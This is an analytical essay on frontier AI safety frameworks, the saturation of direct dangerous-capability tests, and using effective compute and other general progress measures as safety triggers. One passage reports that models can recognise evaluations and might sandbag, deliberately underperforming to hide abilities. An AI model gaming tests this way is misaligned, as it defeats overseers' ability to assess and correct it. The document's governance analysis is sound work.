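# General measures of AI progress as safety triggers in place of direct dangerous-capability tests

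## Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and the strain on direct tests

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish safety frameworks, which are policies on what they will do if a model becomes able to help cause a catastrophe. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, issued the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks, and four more did so later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published by December 2025, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

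The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but the law now requires part of their content. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act commits its signatories to measurable risk tiers. OpenAI (2026) publishes a separate document to show how it meets such duties and keeps its own framework as the foundation.

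Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are stated levels of capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Developers usually describe a threshold in words, as something a person could do with the model's help or the model could do alone. The most common hazards are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, developers run direct tests, which are evaluations of whether it has one particular dangerous capability.

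The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses "evaluation" to mean any structured test of what a model can do in a given domain. It may be an exam, a hacking exercise or a trial with human volunteers. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and scoring, so that anyone can compare one model with another or this year's models with last year's. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* advises developers to choose benchmarks with low saturation. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them.

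### From threshold to test: two examples

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers AI systems that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For models at this level, Anthropic promises automatic filters that block dangerous requests, with exemptions only for trusted users, as well as payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters and security controls to prevent theft of the model. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons.

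Developers have to test for CB-1 with a substitute task, because they can't ask undergraduates to build a weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, describes one such task. Twelve PhD-level biologists with no weapons background had 16 hours and the model's help to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a rubric with 18 critical points, where any mistake would ruin the entire procedure. Anthropic defined a notable result as an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures, and the group averaged 4.3. A smaller group with only the internet did significantly worse, so the model helped, but not enough to produce a complete protocol.

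OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a few categories of dangerous capability and sets two levels in each. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and needs robust safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and needs safeguards while it is still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level in cyber for Astra, a model it had not yet released, based on recent internal evaluations and expert opinion. This wording is typical because a test can often show that a model falls short of a threshold, but it is much harder to build one that shows a model has crossed it. Developers therefore usually ask whether they can still rule the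 capability out.

Cyber results also depend heavily on the choice of test. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator Zvi collects the scores that Anthropic reported for several Claude models. On Cybench, a benchmark of exercises from hacking competitions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96% and Mythos Preview scored 100%. But in a test of whether a model can exploit version 147 of the Firefox browser, Opus 4.7 succeeded fully in 1.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 72%. Cybench was too easy for these models to reveal this large difference in the kind of capability that a cyber threshold covers.

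### Why direct tests are under strain

The tests that give the best evidence take a lot of expert time. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds of assessment, each of which tends to require more resources than the one before. In a relative capability assessment, the developer compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that it has already judged safe. In a bottleneck assessment, it tests the model for a specific skill, such as guiding laboratory work, that experts believe an attacker could not succeed without. In a threat simulation, people work through a substantial part of an attack in a harmless form, with and without the model, and the developer measures the difference.

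For Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited more than a dozen specialists to probe the model's biological knowledge, two chemistry experts, the twelve participants in the virus trial, and ten participants who tried to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. The two trials alone allowed PhD-level biologists up to 352 hours of work with the model, not counting grading. All this took so long that Anthropic ran the expert sessions and the trials on an earlier snapshot of the model, and relied on automated tests to argue that the final version had comparable abilities. Anthropic had already made full assessments less frequent in 2024, lengthening the interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to repeat evaluations when they might have been improving them.

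A developer can avoid the expense of direct tests by arguing that a new model is weaker than one already tested. Zvi describes this reasoning in the biology section for Opus 4.7, where Anthropic had been comfortable with Mythos Preview and the new model was less capable. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the next model's card on the forum LessWrong, objects that the inference holds only if the newer model is no better on any relevant axis, and points to two biological evaluations on which Opus 4.8 outscored Mythos Preview. Anthropic discounted both results. The objection seems logically right, whatever the size of the two differences, because a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at a particular dangerous task.

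Saturation has gone furthest in tests of AI research. Anthropic used to run a suite of automated research tasks to show that its models were far from able to speed up AI development dramatically. In one task, the model rewrites low-level code to make it run faster. Anthropic equated a fourfold speedup with one hour of human work, a 200-fold speedup with eight hours, and a 300-fold speedup with forty. Mythos Preview reached 399-fold. It missed the forty-hour mark on a compiler-writing task, where it passed 77% of the complex tests and the mark was 90%, but Anthropic concluded that the suite no longer gave any evidence that the model was short of the threshold.

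The suite was informative only while models failed it. A model that cannot do a day's research task certainly cannot replace a research department, but one that can may still be unable to, because a department also chooses its problems, copes with ambiguity for weeks and notices when a result is wrong. Anthropic still judged that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It based this judgement mainly on its staff's daily experience with the model, and a small staff survey was consistent with it. An index of overall capability fitted the judgement less well because it had been rising faster than before, which Anthropic attributed to human research rather than help from AI. The company described evidence from trends as noisy and backward-looking, and reports from users as subjective.

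Biological tests are also saturating, though unevenly. Anthropic left out of the card the tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks where the mark for notable capability was 0.80. It scored 0.574 on virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.221. Other tests were not yet saturated. The model could not reliably design DNA fragments that would both assemble properly and evade the screening that gene-synthesis companies use, and it fell well short of the mark in the virus trial. Developers do write harder tests, but the automated ones, which are easy to repeat, are saturating, and much of the remaining evidence comes from trials and expert panels that nobody can run every few weeks.

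Another difficulty is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often distinguish evaluations from real use, even when it did not say so. A model that knows it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Direct tests are very vulnerable to sandbagging because failure is the reassuring result, and a model that hides an ability fails in the same way as one that lacks it. Zvi agreed with Anthropic that recognition of tests was not yet distorting the evaluations much, and in his account of Opus 4.7 sandbagging seemed very rare. Anthropic still will not guarantee that it can keep making the case against sabotage by its models, since the technology may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

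Better tests would not fix the vague wording of the thresholds. "Significantly help" has no natural unit, so a developer has to invent one. Anthropic had each specialist in its expert sessions grade the model's help from 0 to 4. It treated a median of 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, as a signal of CB-1 capability. Mythos Preview received a median of 2. It also passed the marks on the virology tasks, but missed the mark in the virus trial. That trial used PhD-level biologists, while the threshold concerns people with an undergraduate degree. The evidence was therefore mixed, and Anthropic wrote in the card that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes. It applied the safeguards anyway, which is a sensible way to handle the doubt that the tests left.

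The higher biological threshold caused a different problem. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading of the threshold, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave weapons developers significant help, because they make people more productive in general. In May 2026 it rewrote the threshold to cover systems that can "functionally substitute" for the few world-leading specialists a weapons project would otherwise have to recruit. The next month Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also revised the threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July, and said that threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

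Anthropic had run into the underlying problem two years earlier. The first version of its policy relied on tests named in advance, whose results directly affected whether stronger safeguards were required. In October 2024 it replaced them with an affirmative case, which is a reasoned argument, from whatever evidence is available, that a model is still sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic said that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or trigger well before a model is dangerous, and that its most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve each one beforehand was impractical. In the same revision it dropped a fixed safety margin between current models and the thresholds, saying that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how wide the margin should be.

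The reasons for the change are good, but it made companies' commitments harder to check. Outsiders can tell whether a company kept a commitment to a named test and a pass mark. If the company instead commits to making a strong argument, they have to judge the argument, often without the confidential details. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

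### The proposal

One response is to rely less on direct tests and tie safeguards to general measures, which track overall AI progress rather than a specific hazard. The developer would commit in advance to act when a model reached a set value of the measure. It might apply the stronger safeguards themselves, or only run a fuller round of direct tests. Existing frameworks already contain elements of this approach. Anthropic's 2024 policy revision called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements, whichever came first. In its current policy, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or "easier-to-measure" thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards.

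Four general measures are candidates for safety triggers. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take skilled humans. A composite index is a single capability score for each model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Research uplift is the increase in AI researchers' output when they use AI.

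## What a general measure must do to serve as a trigger

A trigger is the observed value of a measure that sets off a promised action, and how good the measure has to be depends on the action. A measure accurate enough for deciding when a company should book its virologists may be far too crude for deciding whether a model is safe to release. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) proposes a rule for laws that single out models by the computation spent on training them. It says that the cruder a measure is as a proxy for risk, the less burdensome and less final the requirement attached to it should be. The rule works equally well for a company's own promises.

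### Four jobs

Scheduling direct tests demands the least of a general measure. Anthropic's 2024 rule used fourfold rises in effective compute for this purpose. If the measure rises too early, the developer runs tests it didn't need, and if it rises too late, the rule's six-month limit keeps the delay short. A scheduling measure therefore needs only evidence that hazards seldom grow much while the measure stays flat. Heim and Koessler think effective compute is already good enough for companies to use in choosing when to test, although they advise regulators against using it.

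Screening means deciding which developers or models need scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission and evaluate the model, but it may contest the presumption. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the site in depth. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, calls such a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". A screen can be imprecise about the hazard because a closer look follows. However, a model that falls below the threshold may never get that closer look, so misses matter more here than in scheduling, and the measure has to apply equally to all developers.

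Substitution is much harder. The general measure replaces the direct test, and the developer adds or omits safeguards based on that measure alone. This requires evidence that the measure predicts the results of direct tests, including for models unlike those used to establish the relationship. Heim and Koessler accept that a high value can justify precautionary safeguards, provided the developer may drop them if closer study shows that they are unnecessary. They don't accept compute alone as the basis for deciding which safeguards a model finally needs. Omitting safeguards because the value is low seems to me the riskiest use, since no later step would correct a mistake.

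Definition is a different job, because here the general measure describes the hazard itself. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop about the automation of AI research, held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The participants saw two dangers in automation. People would understand and control less of the research, and they would have less time to respond to the systems it produced. If the hazard is progress too fast for anyone to respond to, a measure of general progress doesn't have to correlate with some further hazard, but there must be evidence that a rise in the number reflects a real and broad gain in ability. Speed also covers only one of the two dangers. A company short of computing power, for instance, could hand most of its research to AI systems, and understand and control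 less of it, without getting any faster.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

The *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* from the Conference Board, which compiles the main cyclical indexes for the United States, sorts economic series into three kinds by their timing. Coincident indicators, such as employment and production, measure overall activity and so define the business cycle. Leading indicators, such as housing permits and new orders, tend to change direction before the cycle does. Lagging indicators, such as the average duration of unemployment, tend to change direction after it.

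An indicator is leading, coincident or lagging only relative to a chosen event. A composite index of AI capability is coincident with rapid AI progress, because it measures that progress. The same index would lead a cyber hazard if models became generally capable before they became good at breaking into computers, and it would lag a biological hazard if specialised models created that hazard first.

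Toner and colleagues class benchmarks as possible leading indicators of the automation of AI research, because models can usually do a task before companies rely on them for it. Signs from inside companies, such as spending and hiring patterns, are more likely to lag. Hiring could be especially slow to change, since a company might sideline its researchers well before it changed whom it employed. But these signs reflect real use, which benchmarks don't, so they can confirm or undermine an earlier warning. Leading indicators may also give very little warning. The workshop's organisers knew of no benchmarks for proposing research ideas or setting research strategy, and thought evidence of progress on such tasks might appear only shortly before full automation.

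Economists can check whether a leading indicator leads because they have data from many recessions. The Conference Board's *How Are Business Cycles Measured?* (2022) explains that the leading index should forecast the coincident index. AI has no comparable series of catastrophes, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the lack of relevant historical data hampers the measurement of risks such as loss of control. Researchers therefore have to time a warning against some event that comes before a catastrophe, such as a model first passing a direct test. A general measure still has some of the weaknesses of direct tests, because someone needs those tests to establish how much warning it gives.

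### Levels and rates

A level trigger sets off the promised action when a measure reaches a stated value, such as 160 points on an index. A rate trigger does so when the measure rises faster than a stated pace, such as 20 points a year. Level triggers suit hazards that depend on what a model can do. If a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, it is dangerous whether developers took one year or five to build it. Rate triggers suit hazards that depend on how long people have to prepare, but a company that relied only on a rate trigger could pass every dangerous level without having to act, as long as the measure rose slowly enough.

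Some triggers set a level relative to a moving reference point. Anthropic's fourfold rule was one, because each assessment reset the starting value. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers another, which counts a system as frontier AI, and so as a candidate for outside audits, if its performance on a broad suite of general benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. A relative threshold like this doesn't go out of date as models improve. But the number of systems it covers depends on the pace of progress, which doesn't make any particular system safer or more dangerous. The paper concedes that the threshold would cover very few systems if progress slowed, and more if it sped up.

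### Five tests of a measure

Heim and Koessler judge a measure by whether it tracks risk, is easy to calculate, is hard to circumvent, is available early, can be verified by outsiders, and rises with the developer's costs. The last criterion matters mainly to a regulator who wants to spare small firms. A measure used as a safety trigger is best judged by how closely it tracks the hazard, how much warning it gives, how noisy it is, how well it resists distortion, and whether outsiders can check it.

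A general measure must be linked to the hazard. Training compute is linked to it through three correlations. More compute goes with fewer prediction errors, fewer errors with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so the overall link is weaker than any one of them. Even a perfect measure of capability would leave out how many people want to do harm and how good society's defences are, both of which can change while the model stays the same.

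A correlation also supports weaker conclusions than a causal requirement. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposes that frameworks build their triggers on "precursory capabilities", which are skills a model must have before a more dangerous capability is possible. If a skill really is necessary, a model that lacks it cannot have the dangerous capability, so a low score on that skill is reassuring in a way that a low score on a merely correlated measure is not. But experts have to agree on which skills are necessary. Pistillo acknowledges that they might never do so, and that an international standard usually takes about three years, though he thinks developers could begin with the parts on which they already agree.

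**Lead time.** A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for the developer to finish what it promised to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) says that a developer should pair each risk indicator with a level of protection that must be in place when the indicator reaches its threshold. It also says thresholds should include a safety margin, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. The margin has to cover the time it takes to run the tests or build the safeguards, as well as any error in the measure.

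**Noise.** Different measures use different units, so it helps to convert their errors into time. Error in months is the width of a measure's uncertainty interval divided by its current monthly growth. If an index rises 15 points a year and the interval around a model's score is 6 points wide, the error is 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4 years, or about 5 months. If the interval is symmetrical, the true score could be 3 points above the reported one, and a level trigger would then go off about two and a half months late. A developer that expected eight months' warning would have about five and a half.

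For a measure that grows by doubling, the same calculation uses doublings instead of points. If the top of the interval is four times the bottom, the interval spans two doublings. If the measure doubles every six months, the error is one year. The actual intervals of the four general measures differ widely.

Error in months covers only uncertainty in the score, so a measure could have a tiny error and still be unrelated to the hazard. The error also shrinks when growth speeds up, which can look like an improvement. If the index in the example rose 30 points a year, the error would fall to two and a half months, but models would also get from the trigger to the hazard in half the time.

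Noise is worse for rate triggers, because a rate is calculated from the difference between two uncertain scores. If each score could be off by 3 points and the errors are independent, the difference could be off by about 4. Measured growth over a year might then be 15 points, give or take 4. Over three months the difference is just as uncertain, but converting it to an annual rate multiplies the error by four, giving 15 points a year, give or take 17. Three months of data would therefore be too little to distinguish a standstill from a doubling of the pace. A longer window reduces this error but delays the warning.

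**Resistance to distortion.** Companies usually want their models to score well on general benchmarks because high scores attract customers, but if a high score brings expensive obligations, they also have a reason to want a lower one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the same worry about risk estimates, which companies might make artificially low to stay under a limit. Heim and Koessler think training compute is fairly resistant to this, because a developer that cuts compute generally gets a weaker model, whereas a developer can lower a benchmark score and keep the underlying ability. Compute rules can still have legal loopholes, which *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines and proposes ways to fix.

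A company can schedule its own tests using a number that only it can calculate, but a regulator screening an industry needs a number that outsiders can check. Cloud providers can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design, but effective compute depends on confidential details of the training method. Evidence on the automation of AI research is even harder to check. Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". A numerical trigger would still improve on many of the thresholds companies use now. When Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' safety frameworks, every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, partly because the thresholds used words like "severe" with no measurable condition.

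### Two hard cases

The first hard case for any general measure is a small model specialised in biology. Developers train such models on protein or genetic sequences, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how they can predict the effects of mutations and generate new proteins and genes. These abilities help medicine but could also help someone cause harm. Specialised biological tools generally take about a hundred times less compute to train than general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler, and many could not be tested on the language, mathematics and coding tasks that go into a general score. There is a precedent in chemistry, where researchers repurposed a drug-discovery tool called MegaSyn to look for toxic molecules and found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

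A scheduling rule tied to a company's general score would never trigger tests of this model. If the score replaced direct tests, it would offer false reassurance about a model to which it didn't apply. A separate threshold for the domain can partly fix this. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required reports on general models trained with more than 10^26 operations but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It isn't clear that this was the right fix. Data quality matters much more for these biological models than for general ones, outsiders may struggle to verify how much of the data was biological, and a threshold low enough to cover these models may cover a large number of laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that developers often release biological models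 for anyone to download and adapt, which makes safeguards hard to enforce afterwards. A better screen would probably be based on what a model was trained on and what it was built to do.

Small general-purpose models are a separate problem. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examines models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and describes how developers are moving the abilities of large systems into models that run on consumer devices. A compute threshold and a composite index both miss the biology model. A compute threshold could also miss a small general-purpose model, but the index might catch it, because the model can take the tests and would score well.

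In the opposite case, a model is better than its predecessor at almost everything but has gained no new hazardous skill, and its general score passes the trigger. Under a scheduling rule, the company runs a round of direct tests and finds nothing, which costs money but adds a data point on how closely the score follows the hazard. Under a screening rule, the company has to report and evaluate the model, and can then contest the presumption of risk. Under substitution, the company adds unneeded safeguards, and its filters may block legitimate biologists. Each false alarm also gives the company a reason to raise the trigger, perhaps too far. If the trigger defines the hazard as rapid progress, however, this case may not be a false alarm, because such a trigger is meant to catch sudden broad improvement whether or not the model has learned anything about weapons.

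A false alarm, in which the trigger fires although the model has gained no hazardous skill, is hard to recognise. A company can only identify one by testing for hazardous skills directly, and a saturated or badly designed test may miss a real gain. An apparent false alarm is therefore weak grounds for relaxing the trigger unless the direct tests were good enough to detect such a gain.

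## Effective compute and training-compute thresholds

Training compute is the total number of simple arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures how fast a chip performs these operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

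A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone who knew nothing about the model could calculate the same total from the number of chips, their average speed and the training time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and average 40% of that speed, would take about 104 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

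Effective compute adjusts for the fact that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. It is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of today's algorithms relative to those of a reference year. If 2026 algorithms needed a tenth as many operations as 2024 algorithms to reach the same performance, a 2026 model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP in 2024 terms.

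Anthropic (2023) defined effective compute roughly as the compute a model would have needed to match its performance without any improvements in training techniques. To estimate it, a company trains several models of different sizes with one fixed method and plots how their prediction errors fall as compute rises. When a better method produces a new model, the company finds the amount of compute at which the old curve reaches the same error.

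### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

New models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, separate the two with a simple equation:

C = k ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability score, estimated from many benchmarks, and F is its training compute. The slope k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. The researchers estimated k from families of models that share a training method, because differences in score within a family should come from compute alone. They had enough data for three families, all made by Meta, with four models in each. The average slope was 0.168. They then used this slope to calculate b for the leading models of each period, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. Since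 exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6, the compute needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold a year.

The estimate is very sensitive to the slope k. The slope was 0.20 for the LLaMA 2 family, which implies a fourfold gain in efficiency each year, but only 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, which implies a twentyfold gain. A lower slope means that compute adds less to capability, so algorithms must account for more of the observed progress. Including statistical error, the range runs from 1x, meaning no gain, to 50x. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 slope but found no strong reason to exclude it.

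Other researchers' estimates of annual algorithmic progress include an older figure of about 3x and newer ones of 16x to 60x. A rough calculation can reproduce nearly all of this spread. Ho and colleagues find that the scores of leading models rose by 0.55 points a year. With the LLaMA 2 slope, that rise corresponds to a 16-fold annual increase in effective compute. If physical compute grew fivefold a year, the remaining threefold gain came from algorithms. With the LLaMA 3.1 slope, the same rise corresponds to a 98-fold increase in effective compute and an algorithmic gain of about 20x. Scores have risen faster since April 2024, by 0.689 points a year, which raises the algorithmic gain to about 62x with the LLaMA 3.1 slope. Other researchers didn't get their figures this way, but the choice of slope and period alone can change the result twentyfold.

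The estimate also depends on which models are followed. Ho and colleagues' figure of 6x describes the models with the highest scores at each date. When they instead followed the models with the best algorithms for their size of training run, the central estimate was 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x. Efficiency gains may also be larger for big training runs than for small ones, in which case no single number is right for both. The researchers did not have enough data to test this.

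These ranges make effective compute calculated from published estimates a very noisy measure. For a model trained one year after the reference date, a range of 1x to 50x spans 5.6 doublings. With physical compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold a year, or 4.9 doublings. The error in months, as defined earlier, is therefore about 14, and it grows the further the model is from the reference date.

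A company has better information because it can measure the slope for its own training method, but it still has to assume that the old curve continues to the scale of the new model. The same gain in capability would count as a 4x rise in effective compute with the average slope, 3.2x with the LLaMA 2 slope, and 7x with the LLaMA 3.1 slope.

### Compute as a testing schedule

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during a training run. It also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and better tools.

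Anthropic wanted its tests to give warning before a model became dangerous, and aimed for a safety buffer of 6x in effective compute. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the warning could have at most four times as much effective compute by the next test, still less than the sixfold increase that would make it dangerous. The remaining factor of 1.5 allowed training to continue while staff ran the tests. Anthropic promised to pause training if a test triggered the warning and the safeguards weren't ready.

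Turning a buffer in compute into a pass mark on a test was hard. For autonomous capabilities, Anthropic planned tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. The warning threshold was passing half the tasks. Anthropic called this threshold conservative and said it implemented the buffer, but gave no evidence that a model passing half the tasks would need six times as much compute to become dangerous. The sixfold buffer was an aim rather than a measurement, which helps explain why Anthropic dropped it a year later.

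Other companies chose different intervals. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* aimed for tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. The company estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. One would expect this if developers increase model size and training data in equal proportion, since the square root of 6 is about 2.4. The tests were meant to give warning at least one full interval before a model became dangerous. OpenAI chose the shortest interval, promising in 2023 to test "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", as quoted in Zvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

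These rules require tests more often when effective compute grows faster. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a fourfold rise takes ln 4 ÷ ln 15 = 0.51 years, or about six months. If efficiency instead grows 60-fold a year, the same rise takes about three months.

| Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Months per 2x rise | Months per 4x rise | Months per 6x rise |
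|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15x | 3.1 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| 6x | 30x | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 60x | 300x | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

The efficiency estimates in the table differ by a factor of 20, but the intervals differ only by a factor of about two because the intervals depend on the logarithm of growth. A schedule can therefore work even if the efficiency estimate is poor. The figures assume smooth growth, but companies train models in large jumps. A new model might have ten times the effective compute of the last one, which is why both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to run tests during training as well as after it.

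Fine-tuning was a bigger problem because Anthropic had no way to convert improvements from fine-tuning, prompting and agent software into effective compute. Its revised policy of October 2024 counted them in calendar time instead, which is why the fourfold rule, kept from the earlier policy, also had a six-month limit. The revised policy now defined effective compute by performance on tasks relevant to Anthropic's capability thresholds, such as coding and science, but Anthropic described the method as an "open research question" and said it might replace the measure.

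The 2024 policy also used effective compute to decide when to pause training. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could provide, the company promised not to train another model that was equally or more capable. It would compare the two models' effective compute while the new one was in training and pause if the new one reached the first one's level. Effective compute could therefore substitute for direct tests of the new model, since it alone could stop the training run. This substitution was cautious because direct tests had already placed the first model above the threshold, or at least failed to rule that out, and because the measure could only add restrictions.

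Anthropic's policy of May 2025 still included the fourfold rule, but Anthropic removed it in the February 2026 rewrite. In the current version, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The policy does not quantify that phrase. It now uses a multiplied scale-up in compute and algorithms only to illustrate what doubling the rate of progress would mean.

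Other developers have also looked for early warning in measures other than compute. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes automated tests that staff can run often, with deeper expert work to check that those tests measure the right things. Google DeepMind added a lower tier of capability levels in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, explains that reaching this tier triggers an assessment before a model reaches the more serious level. These approaches measure the hazards more directly than a multiple of compute does, but they depend on tests that still work.

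Anthropic's change makes the timing of tests easier to predict but leaves more to the company's judgement. In six months, effective compute would rise about fourfold if efficiency grew 3x a year, close to the old rule's threshold, but 17-fold if efficiency grew 60x a year. The separate analysis of much more capable models should catch a jump that large if the company recognises it. Outsiders could never check the fourfold rule, but Anthropic's staff and board could use it to hold the company to a definite number.

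### Legal thresholds on raw compute

Lawmakers set thresholds in physical compute, without adjusting for algorithms. Since August 2025, the EU has presumed that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect in January 2027. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would exceed the EU threshold but not the two American ones.

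An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also started with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The legislature later added a condition that the compute must cost more than $100 million, and a separate category for models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. These additions show two weaknesses of a bare compute threshold. Compute gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies, and a developer can make a powerful model by improving somebody else's.

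The best argument for compute as a first filter is that developers can work out before training begins whether a run will cross a threshold, using the planned size of the model and its training data. A regulator could therefore require notice and security measures before the model exists, which isn't possible with direct tests or measures based on a model's performance. Compute is also hard to hide, because a run large enough to cross these thresholds occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

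A fixed threshold, though, gets worse over time in two opposite ways. As developers buy more chips, more models cross it, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Better algorithms also let models below it do what once required far more compute. If algorithmic efficiency grows 6x a year, performance that took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would take about 3 × 10^23 two years later. Raising the threshold reduces the first problem but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends that any threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. The European Commission can both change the EU's threshold and designate models below it. The power to designate models is probably more useful, because no single threshold can fix both problems.

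### Ways that training compute can mislead

In the reinforcement learning stage of training, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Critics of compute thresholds point out that this can greatly improve a model's reasoning and coding with less compute than the original training run. A developer who counted only the original run would miss this additional compute, but California's definition includes reinforcement learning and other later modifications. A harder objection to answer is that an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more to a dangerous skill than one used for learning to predict text, so adding the two together gives a correct total that is a worse guide to capability. The total can also keep rising after release, so a model may cross a legal threshold long after its developer first assessed it.

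A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. This takes extra compute each time someone uses the model, and the training total doesn't include it. Two people with the same model could therefore get quite different capabilities from it. Defenders of the thresholds can reply that the closer study after a screen can include tests that give the model ample compute, and that the extra expense limits what a poorly funded attacker can do. That expense may help prevent biological misuse by an individual, but it is much less of an obstacle to a government planning an attack, or to a developer that runs thousands of copies of a model on its own research.

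**Distillation.** A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, giving it much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimates because the compute used in the final training run does not adequately explain such a model's capability. A legal threshold can also count the compute used to produce the training data, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act includes synthetic data generation in its total. This works reasonably well when one company owns both models, but badly when an outsider collects the larger model's answers through an ordinary customer account, because the outsider may not know how much compute went into the larger model and has an incentive to leave it out. Distillation is the most serious of these gaps for a regulator because the small model may end up with a developer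 that has never been subject to the rules.

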